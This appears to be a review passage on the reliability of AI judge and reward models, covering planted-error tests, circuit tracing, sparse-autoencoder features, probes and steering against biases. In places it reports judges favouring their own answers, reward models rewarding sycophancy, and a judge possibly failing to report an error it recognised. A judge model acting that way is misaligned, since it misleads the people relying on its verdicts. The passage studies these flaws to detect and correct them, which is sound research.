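In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), judges with a list of error codes were more likely than human experts to say an error was present. The judges were most reliable on explicit errors they could verify from the surface of the text. An exception to their tendency to report errors was "late termination", a label they rarely used but usually applied correctly.

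Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, used a list of errors mainly to test judges. Graduate students familiar with language models' typical mistakes drew up 22 categories of changes to an answer. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo make these changes to good answers, and people checked the results. This produced 1,884 answers with a planted error and 516 with a harmless change, such as a paraphrase. On average, the five AI judges tested missed more than half of the errors.

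The researchers also tried telling the judge which quality to assess, for example to look for hallucinations in answers to factual questions. These are some of the results for GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

| Task and prompt | Factual errors missed | Reasoning errors missed | False alarms on harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one answer, basic prompt | 54% | 25% | 29% |
| Score one answer, with named quality and rubric | 76% | 37% | 3% |
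| Compare two answers, basic prompt | 46% | 35% | 26% |
| Compare two answers, with named quality | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| Score one answer against a correct reference | 11% | 4% | 37% |

When GPT-4-Turbo scored single answers, the extra guidance almost eliminated false alarms but caused it to miss more errors. This may be partly because the rubric allowed only scores from 1 to 3, so a small error or a harmless change might not lower the score. Extending the scale to 5 helped slightly.

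When the judge compared two answers, naming the quality in its instructions reduced missed errors in all four areas tested but led to a few more false alarms. Giving the judge a correct reference answer helped much more than any of these instructions, although the judge then also often marked down harmless changes.

Evidence about the particular case also mattered more than general knowledge in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026). The study planted eight types of error in the work of AI agents that use electronic health records. Judges needed to see the record system's responses to catch errors that the agent's final answer could hide. Seeing the agent's reasoning added little, and judges with specialised medical training were not necessarily better.

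### Knowing where and knowing why

The prompts in these experiments listed errors for the judges to look for, but didn't explain what causes them. There is fairly good evidence that knowing where models fail can help an AI judge, but very little on whether understanding the causes would help it further. A direct test would give two judges the same list of errors and explain the causes to only one.

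An explanation would be most useful for errors that are not on the list. A judge warned only about miscounted letters may not think to double-check whether two long serial numbers match, while one that also knows about tokens could realize that it should, if it applies what it knows. But a designer could foresee the same problem and add serial numbers to the list, so that the judge would need only the warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did something similar when they used their formula to find the apartment that the model would misprice.

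Such warnings can go out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that a more accurate version of an AI can make a human-AI team perform worse if it errs on cases where people had learned to trust the AI. Broad types of failure may last longer. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sorted the failures in 100,000 chatbot conversations into types, then replaced the original responses from 2024 with responses from three current models. Failures became much rarer, but the mix of types stayed about the same.

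Designers cannot rely on users' complaints to keep a list current, because in 79% of the original failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Some of those users may have noticed the problem without saying so, but the conversation still would not have alerted the developer.

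## How does a judge model arrive at its score?

Designers can list a judge's known errors without knowing how it computes a score from an answer. Researchers have begun to trace that computation in judges with public weights.

Feldhus and colleagues start with two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, rated their similarity 3 out of 5. When asked a yes-or-no question about whether they were similar, it answered no. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a judge could count only 4 and 5 as similar. But switching from ratings to yes-or-no questions could change a judge's results even if the judged text stayed the same.

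The researchers studied five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters to find out where in the model the two formats diverge. The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, whether one sentence followed from another, how similar two sentences were, how positive a review was, and how helpful a chatbot's answer was.

### From two prompts to a circuit

The method compares a judge's computation on two prompts, which the researchers call a minimal pair. Both use the same template and have the same number of tokens, but their contents deserve opposite ratings, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. For each prompt, the researchers calculate the expected rating by multiplying each possible rating by its probability and adding the results. Small changes inside the model can move this number even when the most likely rating stays the same.

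Suppose the expected rating is 4.6 for the good sentence and 1.6 for the bad one. The researchers then look for the connections that carry this difference of 3 points. A connection, or edge, leads from one component's output to another component's input. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges on the grammar task, too many to patch one at a time, so the researchers estimate each edge's effect:

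estimated effect = (sender's output on the good prompt − its output on the bad prompt) · gradient at the receiver

The gradient gives how much the expected rating would change for a small increase in each number in the receiver's input. If the sender outputs (2, 1) on the good prompt and (1, 3) on the bad one, the difference is (1, −2). With a gradient of (0.5, 0.1), the estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 rating points. Running the model forwards and then calculating backwards from the rating gives every gradient at once.

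A gradient is accurate only for small changes, and activations on two different sentences can differ a lot. The researchers therefore checked the estimates by running the model on the bad prompt, restoring the highest-ranked edges to their values from the good prompt, and measuring how much of the difference came back:

share recovered = (rating after restoring − rating on bad prompt) / (rating on good prompt − rating on bad prompt)

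If restoring the edges raises the rating from 1.6 to 4.3, they recover 2.7 of the 3 points, or 90%.

In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference for the median pair. Random edges recovered almost nothing. Gemma-3-27B needed only five edges to judge chatbot answers. The exceptions were Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two tasks each. Gemma-3-12B recovered almost nothing on reviews and chatbot answers. Llama-3.1-8B recovered slowly when judging whether one sentence follows from another, and never recovered much more than 40% on reviews.

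The 200 edges carry the difference between two prompts. The rest of the model still does what the prompts have in common, such as processing the instructions and predicting that a number should come next, so this finding does not mean that 200 edges could judge on their own.

Other methods can also select different edges. ACDC, an older method, tests each edge separately and deletes those that make little difference. Feldhus and colleagues compared the two methods on ten pairs from one task. Of all the edges that either method selected, only 2–3% appeared in both circuits. The overlap was larger for whole components, at 16% in Qwen2.5-7B and 31% in Gemma-3-12B. All these figures are above chance, but a published circuit may still not be the only set of components worth examining.

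### A shared evaluator with separate outputs

Feldhus and colleagues next traced a second circuit for each task, using prompts that asked for a label such as "yes" or "no" instead of a rating. They call the part common to both circuits the latent evaluator, and the parts found in only one circuit task formatters. They hypothesize that the shared evaluator judges the content and the formatters turn the result into a number or a word. On the grammar task, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma-3-12B were in both circuits, 9 were only in the rating circuit and 5 were only in the label circuit. The three shared heads are in the model's last three layers, so the model does not simply finish judging and then start formatting.

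To see whether the shared part is specific to judging, the researchers set its components' outputs to zero and gave the models multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they removed equally large random sets of components. These are the results on clinical knowledge, where guessing would score about 25%:

| Model | Intact | Shared evaluator removed | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
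| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |

In Gemma-3-12B, removing the shared evaluator hurt exam performance much more than removing random components did. Removing only its three attention heads lowered scores by 14 to 18 points on each of three subjects, while removing three random heads had almost no effect. This model therefore relies on some of the same components to judge and to answer exam questions. The researchers conclude that in the other four models, the shared evaluator is largely separate from general knowledge.

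The evidence for that separation is weaker than it looks. The random sets matched the shared evaluator in the number and type of components but not in depth, so they could include early components on which the whole model depends. The researchers also showed that judging collapses by a different method, replacing edges with their values from the opposite prompt instead of setting components to zero. On a test of completing factual sentences, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 45% to 5% without its shared evaluator and to 3% without random components. Both removals left the model almost unable to recall facts, so the comparison can't show that its shared evaluator is specific to judging.

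A more direct test copies the shared evaluator's activations from a prompt with a high rating into a prompt that normally gets a negative label. If those activations carry the judgment, the label should become positive. In Qwen2.5-7B, it became positive in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and 66% on reviews. But across all models, more than half of the labels changed in only 7 of the 24 combinations of model and task with results. In Gemma-3-27B, 97% of labels changed on sentence similarity and at most 5% on every other task.

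Feldhus and colleagues think the formatters did not accept the copied activations in the failed cases, but acknowledge that the shared evaluator's activations might instead be specific to one format. To support their explanation, they steered Qwen2.5-7B with a direction computed from grammar ratings. This raised its average rating from 2.75 to 4.94 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, so different tasks seem to share a direction for "good". However, both sets of prompts asked for ratings. When the researchers computed a direction from yes-or-no prompts, ratings fell in two models, barely changed in two and rose by 0.4 points in one.

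The evidence that a model forms its judgment independently of the output format is therefore strong for Qwen2.5-7B and tentative for the other models. Either way, a designer should test a judge in the format it will use, because comparing judges across formats partly measures how well they handle each format.

### How a planted error lowers a rating

Feldhus and colleagues compared whole sentences or answers. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) instead traced the effect of a single error in two models that other researchers had trained specifically to grade text: Themis, built on Llama-3-8B, and Prometheus, built on Mistral-7B. Both have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

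GPT-4o inserted one error into each news summary and recorded which tokens it had changed. Four types of error made a summary harder to read: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling, or words or sentences out of order. The other four made it inaccurate: a swapped name, a changed number or date, a wrong pronoun, or a negation or opposite that reversed the meaning. The judges rated each summary from 1 to 5 with and without the error. Vasava and Jiang then copied activations from the run on the correct summary into the run on the flawed one, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the original rating. They also switched off each of the 1,024 attention heads in turn.

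Their results suggest the following sequence:

1. In layers 0 to 5, MLPs register the error at the changed token.
2. Attention compares the changed token with other text. For a wrong preposition, the effect spreads to the next two or three tokens. For a swapped name or number, it stays at the changed token in the middle layers, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the judge is retrieving information from the article.
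3. Certain heads push the rating down while others hold it up. In Themis, layers 10 and 11 contain 30% of the heads with a noticeable effect, compared with 6% if such heads were spread evenly. In Prometheus, layers 10 to 15 contain 40%, compared with an expected 19%.
4. Attention carries the result to the last token of the prompt, mainly in layers 13 to 15 in Themis and over a wider range in Prometheus.
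5. MLPs in the upper layers turn the result into a rating. With the logit lens, the five possible ratings have almost no probability until about layer 22 in Themis. The steepest rise comes at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus.

The judges also differ in the last layer, where the MLP strengthens the rating in Themis but pushes against it in Prometheus. The rating settled at the same layers on a second collection of news summaries.

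Themis may determine its score before layer 26, because the logit lens can miss information that earlier layers encode in another form. The patching results support this, since information about the error reaches the last token by about layer 15.

The interpretation of step 2 is also uncertain. A judge might lower its rating when a name is swapped because the new name contradicts the article, or because it looks odd in that sentence. Making the same swap in the article would help separate these explanations, because the rating should largely recover if the judge compares the two texts.

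### What training a judge changes

Vasava and Jiang repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B, the model Themis was trained from. Llama-3-8B already had the attention step around layer 13, and its upper MLPs affected the rating about as much as those in Themis.

The base model and Themis differed in two main ways. At the last token, MLPs below layer 15 had an average effect of 0.056 in the base model and 0.010 in Themis, on a scale where 1 means that restoring one layer recovers the whole rating. The rating also settled at layer 28 instead of layer 26. Training a judge thus seems to have reorganised an existing computation more than it created a new one. If so, a designer could learn something about a judge from research on the ordinary language model it was trained from. Vasava and Jiang did not run the same comparison for Prometheus.

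The five steps describe how a judge reacts to an error but don't explain why it overlooks one, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants a more reliable judge. The study includes only summaries whose rating changed after the error, because patching has nothing to restore if the rating stays the same. When the researchers required the expected rating to move by at least 0.05 points, only 25–40% of the readability errors and 50–70% of the factual errors qualified.

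The study's findings also differ in part from those of Feldhus and colleagues. Attention heads matter in Themis, but the shared evaluator that Feldhus and colleagues found in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B consists of eight MLPs and no attention heads. This may be because their definition includes only components that three different tasks share in both output formats.

### What adds up to a reward

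Reward models are an easier place to start, because the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's vector. But the individual numbers have no obvious meaning. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model that adds up more readable features instead.

They cut a Llama-3 model off halfway through its layers and passed the last token's activations through a sparse autoencoder. In the version based on the 8-billion-weight model, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The reward is

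reward = sum of (strength of each active feature × its weight).

GPT-4o named the features after reading the texts that activated them. These are four of the examples:

| GPT-4o's label | Weight | One text that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | The end of a chemistry calculation |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An offer to answer further questions |
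| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke about three nationalities in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete the evidence of a hack |

An offer to answer further questions has little to do with ethics, so the second feature may partly reward a polite ending. This would not be surprising, since *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) discusses reward models that favour exclamation marks. A designer could check by adding the same polite sentence to many answers and seeing whether their rewards rise. This test requires only the model's outputs, but the designer might not think of it without seeing the feature.

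Because the reward is a sum, changing a feature's weight has a predictable effect. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weight of a safety feature, the preferred answers to safety questions received higher rewards, while other rewards hardly changed.

Their model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for the best conventional model of about 8 billion weights in their comparison. This suggests that a reward model can use readable features without losing accuracy. But a version with a random encoder instead of the trained one still scored 68.4, so good accuracy is little evidence that the labels describe the features correctly.

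### Features in ordinary reward models

Most reward models do not have readable features built in. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of two conventional reward models with 1 and 3 billion weights. They ranked its 16,384 features by how differently they responded to chosen and rejected answers in safety data:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

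Here h⁺ is a feature's total strength on chosen answers, h⁻ is its total strength on rejected answers, and C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 of them. In a separate check on 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same relevance score more than 80% of the time.

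The top feature had a score of 0.59, so it was more active on the chosen, safer answers. Yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm, possibly because a safe answer often names the harm to refuse the request. A designer who read only that description could easily get the feature's role backwards.

The researchers tested the features by using them to select training data. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on the 0.5% of pairs in which the safety features differed most, roughly 500 out of 102,000, and trained a new reward model with 1 billion weights. Its safety accuracy fell from 92.3% to 83.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 89%. Swapping the same number of labels at random did not reduce safety accuracy. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy to 94.2%.

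This shows that the features help find the training examples that teach a reward model about safety. The researchers did not edit the features and measure the effect on the reward, so the result does not establish that the model uses them to compute its rewards. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) identifies one feature for mathematical symbols and another for words such as "think" and "remember", but explicitly makes no claim that either causes good reasoning.

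Knowing how a judge's internal features overlap could help a designer anticipate the side effects of correcting a bias. Sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, appeared in all five reward models that *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that exploits of sycophancy and of length bias occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's activations. A detector trained on one also detected the other, and a model trained to exploit one bias also exploited the other more. A designer who corrects for length should check whether sycophancy changes too, which again requires only behavioural tests.

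### From small judges to current ones

Tracing a judge takes much more work than testing it. Vasava and Jiang used about 800 GPU hours on two small judges, while a designer can ask a judge the same question in two formats with just two requests. The extra work is easier to justify when it lets an engineer change the judge or read a better score from its activations than the one it outputs.

The prompted judges in these experiments also gave their rating without writing out any reasoning. Many current judges reason in writing first, so their score depends on that text as well as on the answer being judged. A mistake could enter at any point in the text, and an engineer would have to trace the computation through hundreds of generated tokens instead of a single step from prompt to rating.

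## Can a judge's internals reveal or correct its wrong verdicts?

When a judge's verdict is wrong, its activations may still contain enough information to recover the right one. An engineer could then read out the right verdict with a probe, or steer the judge away from whatever misled it. Both methods require the judge's weights, so they need to work better than methods that don't, such as swapping the order of the answers, deleting misleading text or fitting a simple rule to human labels.

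### Reading a better verdict from the activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the judge must pick which of two answers better follows the user's instruction. In this part, the worse answer looks better. For example, if the user asks for a one-sentence summary, one answer might be a plain sentence and the other a polished page.

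The judges did worse than guessing, matching the human labels 48.3% of the time. Averaging over both orders of the answers usually helps, but here it lowered the match to 45.6%, because a preference for one position had partly hidden the judges' preference for longer answers. On the benchmark's easy part, the same judges had a median accuracy of 89%.

The researchers then applied the logit lens to every layer, which gave one provisional verdict per layer, and averaged these over both orders. They used human labels to train a probe that gives each layer a weight:

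P(first answer is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + sum of each layer's weight × its provisional verdict))

Suppose a judge has three layers, with provisional verdicts of 0.5, 1.0 and −0.8, where positive numbers favour the first answer. The judge outputs the last layer's verdict, so it picks the second answer. If the probe's weights are 1, 2 and 0.5, with b = 0, the sum is 0.5 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.1, and the probe gives the first answer an 89% chance of being better.

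This lens probe was right on 75.8% of the comparisons left out of its training. Another probe, which used a 48-number summary of the activations themselves, was right 84.6% of the time, and neither probe changed the judge.

### Did the probes just learn to prefer short answers?

On this benchmark, the rule "prefer the shorter answer" is right 79.9% of the time. It beats the lens probe, comes within five points of the activation probe, and doesn't need a judge. The probes could easily have learned the same rule, because they were trained on labels from the same benchmark. If some layer favours longer answers, a probe can favour shorter ones by giving that layer a negative weight.

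Mukherjee and Sitaram checked this by predicting the activations from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and subtracting the prediction before training the probes. The activation probe's accuracy fell to 68.6% and the lens probe's to 61.0%, while probes trained on shuffled labels got about 50%. On a subset of comparisons with balanced lengths, the probe was right 68.4% of the time and the averaged verdicts 48.2%.

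A little over half of the activation probe's lead over guessing remains after surface features such as length are removed. That figure could be too low, because removing length also removes any real information about quality that correlates with length. It could also be too high, because the researchers could remove only the surface features they had measured.

They point out that the length rule would make a poor judge elsewhere. It needs labels to establish which length to prefer, and on JudgeBench, where length is almost unrelated to quality, a length rule is right only 52% of the time. But the probes also need labels from the benchmark they are used on. When tested on benchmarks they had not trained on, they beat the judge's verdicts on only one of eight. A probe trained on several datasets together did gain about 3 points on a new one.

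Probes transfer somewhat better between judges. A probe trained on 49 judges improved the accuracy of the remaining one by an average of 7.7 points on LLMBar, without any labels for that judge's verdicts. On JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, it slightly reduced accuracy.

### Where the probes help and where they don't

The researchers propose a surface-confound score to tell in advance whether a probe is worth training. The score is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the human label from only the lengths of the two answers. A score of 0.5 means length is useless for predicting the label, and 1 means it predicts the label perfectly. Computing the score requires a sample of human labels but no access to the judge.

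These are the average results for the 50 judges on eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict averaged over both orders | Lens probe | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
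| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

The lens probe gained 30 points over averaged verdicts on LLMBar and 16 on RewardBench 2. Its mean gain on the other six benchmarks was only about 1.5 points. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, it did slightly worse than running both orders.

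The surface-confound score and the lens probe's gain have a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean that both put the benchmarks in exactly the same order. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured the gain over single-order verdicts, but using averaged verdicts gives the same order of benchmarks and so the same correlation. The correlation stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when they dropped any one benchmark, and a second run of the experiment confirmed it. The judges' own accuracy predicted the gain much less well, with a correlation of 0.21.

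Part of this relationship is built in, however, because the score measures how well a rule about length can do, and a probe can learn such a rule from the activations. The gain would therefore rise with the score even if the probes recovered only length. On RewardBench 2, the surface features alone predict the label 98% of the time, and after the researchers removed them, the probe did only 8.6 points better than with shuffled labels. Because the surface features leave so little to explain, this benchmark can't show whether the judges' activations also contained a sound comparison of the answers.

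The researchers expected no gain from the probe when a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, because the judge can't be swayed by which of two answers is longer or comes first. They tested this on two sets of human-scored answers in Indian languages. On one, the judges' scores correlated with the human scores at −0.006 and the probe's at 0.017. On the other, the correlations were 0.013 for the judges and −0.053 for the probe.

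The probes added nothing, but the judges' own scores were unrelated to the human scores. These open-weight models may have been unable to assess the answers, in which case the probes had nothing to recover. With only 80 human scores per set, a modest improvement would also have been hard to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence about rubric scoring in general.

Earlier work gives more reason for optimism about single scores. According to Mukherjee and Sitaram, a 2025 method called LAGER agrees with human ratings better than the judge's final score does. It combines the scores that the judge's different layers would give, without training a probe. Also in 2025, Maiya and colleagues found that probes extracted preferences more accurately than asking the model did, across four model families and six datasets. Other researchers found that probes help when a judge's probabilities for the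 possible scores are badly calibrated. Surface features are thus only one reason a final score may be worse than one derived from the judge's activations.

### Other uses for the same labels

A designer with enough human labels to train a probe could also use them in other ways. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared several remedies with 256 labels for each of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. Single verdicts were right 56.8% of the time, a majority vote of five 58.1%, averaging over both orders 60.0%, and a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position 61.7%. The lens probe was right 68.2% of the time.

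The probe's advantage came entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where it led each alternative by 17 to 21 points. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena it was level or slightly behind. None of the alternatives can learn from labels, so the comparison omits the obvious way to use labels without looking inside the judge, fitting a rule about length. Such a rule scores about 80% on LLMBar and 96% on RewardBench 2.

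Fine-tuning can also learn from labels. The researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, on four judges and three benchmarks. These are the results with 256 labels:

| Method | LLMBar | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own verdict | 43.7% | 54.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Lens probe | 77.4% | 53.7% | 59.2% | 63.4% |
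| LoRA fine-tuning | 88.1% | 53.7% | 75.3% | 72.4% |

LoRA gained about twice as much as the probe on average. The probe lost 7.5 points on the safety data, although the paper describes its performance there as flat.

In another comparison, the probe beat fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned all 24 billion weights of a judge, Mistral-Small, on 3,349 labels. On 590 test comparisons, the original judge was right 70.0% of the time, the fine-tuned judge 65.9% and the probe 75.3%. Fine-tuning lowered the judge's accuracy on safety from 71.6% to 56.9%. The researchers used default settings, and they don't claim that probes beat fine-tuning done well.

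The probe requires far fewer resources than full retraining, though. For this judge, it has 41 adjustable numbers, compared with 23.6 billion for retraining, and an engineer can discard it without affecting the judge. Like the swap test, it requires two runs per comparison.

The researchers also used the probe's verdicts as training data. They had a 7-billion-weight judge label pairs of answers from LLMBar, and trained a small model to prefer the answers labelled as better. On 80 held-out pairs, the small model chose the better answer 46.3% of the time when trained on the judge's own verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the probe's verdicts and 82.5% when trained on human labels. A model that had learned only to prefer shorter answers could also do well on this test. On RewardBench 2, where the judge's verdicts were already good training data, the probe's labels improved accuracy by at most about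 3 points.

### Did the judge use what the probe found?

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims, and the probes support only the weakest, which is that one can decode the preferred answer from the activations. Because a probe trains on human labels, it may combine information that the judge itself never combined, such as the length of an answer and the wording of the request.

To test whether the activations influence the verdict, the researchers copied activations at the point of decision from one answer order to the other in 41 of the judges, one layer at a time. The earliest layer at which this usually flipped the verdict was about 58% of the way through the network, while the logit lens could not read the final verdict until about 91%. As in Themis, information that determined the verdict was therefore present before the logit lens could read it. These depths are approximate because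 the researchers tried only ten depths, on 8 to 12 comparisons per judge.

They also edited the judges' internals to reduce these biases. Switching off attention heads chosen on one benchmark reduced position bias by 51% on others, so much the same heads are behind the bias across datasets. For length bias, they found a direction in each judge's residual stream and deleted it. This moved the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11, so the judges no longer favoured longer answers, but their agreement with human labels did not improve.

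Removing a judge's biases one at a time makes it more accurate only if something better then determines its verdicts. Suppose a judge can't tell which of two proofs is valid and always picks the longer one. Without the length bias it still can't tell, so it makes just as many errors, and they are harder to predict.

It is still unclear whether the judges used the information that the probes found. The researchers found almost no correlation (0.06) between how early one could flip each judge's verdict and how much a probe improved on it. The answer matters to someone who wants to know whether a judge recognised an error and failed to report it, but a designer who only wants better scores doesn't need it.

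### Seven biases as directions

Deleting a direction treats every answer in the same way. A more precise correction would find out what a misleading cue does to the activations and undo only that. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tried this with seven biases. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and added a favourable or an unfavourable cue to each, without changing the facts. Judges then scored the answers from 1 to 10. Llama-3.1-8B gave the unaltered answers an average of 5.84, and the cues changed its scores as follows:

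| Bias | Unfavourable cue | Change | Favourable cue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | Few past reviewers liked the answer | −1.56 | Most past reviewers liked it | −0.46 |
| Diversity | The author is a known extremist | −0.94 | The author is an LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 |
| Authority | "Citation needed" marks | −0.79 | A plausible-looking citation | +0.02 |
| Verbosity | Slightly shorter wording | −0.60 | Slightly longer wording | +0.16 |
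| Refinement | Nobody has reviewed this AI output | −0.57 | An expert has revised the answer | +0.77 |
| Prestige | The answer comes from GPT-2 | −0.38 | The answer comes from GPT-4 | +0.01 |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone | −0.07 | Scholarly tone | +0.17 |

Unfavourable cues lowered the scores that all seven tested judges gave, by an average of 0.85 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 for GPT-4.1. Favourable cues had much less effect, and a note that most reviewers had liked an answer even lowered the score Llama gave it.

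A bad review might be a reasonable ground for a lower score. To address this objection, Xu and colleagues showed the answers with and without the cues to people, who rated the two versions as about equal in quality. But they saw both versions side by side and could tell that the answer was the same, whereas the judge saw only one version and so had more reason to treat the cue as evidence.

To find the direction for a bias, the researchers selected pairs of original and altered answers in which the cue had changed the score by at least 2 points. They subtracted the original answer's activations at the last token from the altered answer's, and summarised the differences as a single direction of length 1.

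Suppose one answer's activations are (2, 1) without the note and (2.3, 4) with it, a difference of (0.3, 3). For another answer, the difference is (−0.3, 3). The average difference is (0, 3), which gives the direction (0, 1). Subtracting three times this direction from the first answer's activations with the note gives (2.3, 1), close to the (2, 1) without it.

The researchers also computed directions by training classifiers to separate the activations of original answers from those of strongly affected ones. These directions had a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.65 with the earlier ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, so the bias direction depends partly on how it is estimated. A single direction also accounted for only 39–47% of the variation in the differences, while five accounted for 83–89%.

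### Steering scores down and back up

If a direction influences the score, adding it to the activations of an unaltered answer should lower the score, and subtracting it from those of an answer with a cue should raise it again. Xu and colleagues did both with Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the effect as the average distance by which scores would have to move to turn one set of scores into the other:

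| Bias | Adding the cue to the text | Steering with the bias's direction | Steering with other biases' directions | Steering with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Diversity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Refinement | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Random directions of the same strength had little effect, so the large shifts don't come just from disturbing the model. Directions for other biases had a medium effect, which suggests that the biases share a component that lowers scores and that each also has its own component.

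Steering had about twice the effect of the cue itself because the researchers chose the greatest strength that still produced valid scores and kept the answers in roughly the right order. The experiment shows that these directions can control the score, but it doesn't establish that a bad review lowers a score mainly through this direction, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

The reverse experiment, subtracting the direction, matters more for correcting a judge. On answers the researchers had not used to compute the direction, subtracting it closed 54% of the gap to the original scores for authority cues, 51% for bandwagon cues and 45% for refinement cues. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer without the cue closed only 9–15% of the gap.

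That rewriting is a weak baseline. In the bandwagon and refinement cases, the answer is unchanged, so a program that deletes the added note restores the original text and score. Xu and colleagues left this remedy out because a designer wouldn't know in advance where a misleading cue came from. But their steering also relied on information a designer wouldn't have. They applied it only to answers whose scores they knew had fallen by at least 2 points, and they used the direction for the right bias. If the correction were applied to every answer, it could raise scores that were already fair.

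The researchers present steering as a way to test causes rather than a finished remedy. They suggest that a later system could apply steering only when the activations indicate a bias.

### Predicting which scores a cue has lowered

Such a system would need a reliable warning. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on how far each layer's activations extend along the bias directions, to predict whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least 1 point. On three benchmarks not used in its training, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.82. A language model that read the text without training for the task had an AUROC of about 0.63.

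A classifier with many additional features did better on familiar benchmarks, scoring 0.93, but fell to 0.75 on unseen ones. So the bias directions seem to generalise better than the other information in the activations.

But the comparison with text is uneven, because only the classifiers that read activations had training examples. The three benchmarks also contained new questions but the same seven kinds of cue as those examples. A trained text classifier could learn to spot a note about reviewers and learn how much such notes usually lower a score. Showing that activations add something would require comparing both kinds of trained classifier on a kind of cue that neither had seen.

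Unlike the probes for preferred answers, the method needs no human labels, because the designer creates both versions of each answer and the judge's own scores show which cues had an effect. But the same pairs also reveal the bias without access to the judge's internals, so the designer could use them to decide which notes to delete before judging.

### Steering a judge away from its own answers

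Deleting text can't remove self-preference, because the judge may favour its own answer even if nothing in the prompt identifies the author. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared further training with steering, the two remedies that Pombal and colleagues later suggested, on Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to choose between its own summaries of news articles and those by GPT-3.5. Three other models decided by majority vote which summary was better. The researchers excluded votes that changed when they swapped the summaries.

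The researchers sorted the remaining votes into biased votes (Llama wrongly chose its own summary), correct votes for Llama's summary, and correct votes for GPT-3.5's. They built a steering vector either by averaging the difference in activations between unbiased and biased votes or by adjusting a vector step by step until it produced the desired votes. They did this with prompts that hid who wrote each summary and with prompts that revealed it.

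| Method | Biased votes changed | Correct votes for itself changed | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Three of the four vectors changed 97% of the biased votes, but they also changed many correct ones. If each group contained 100 votes, the averaged vector with hidden authors would correct 97 votes and spoil 110 (87 + 23), while fine-tuning would correct 49 and spoil 19.

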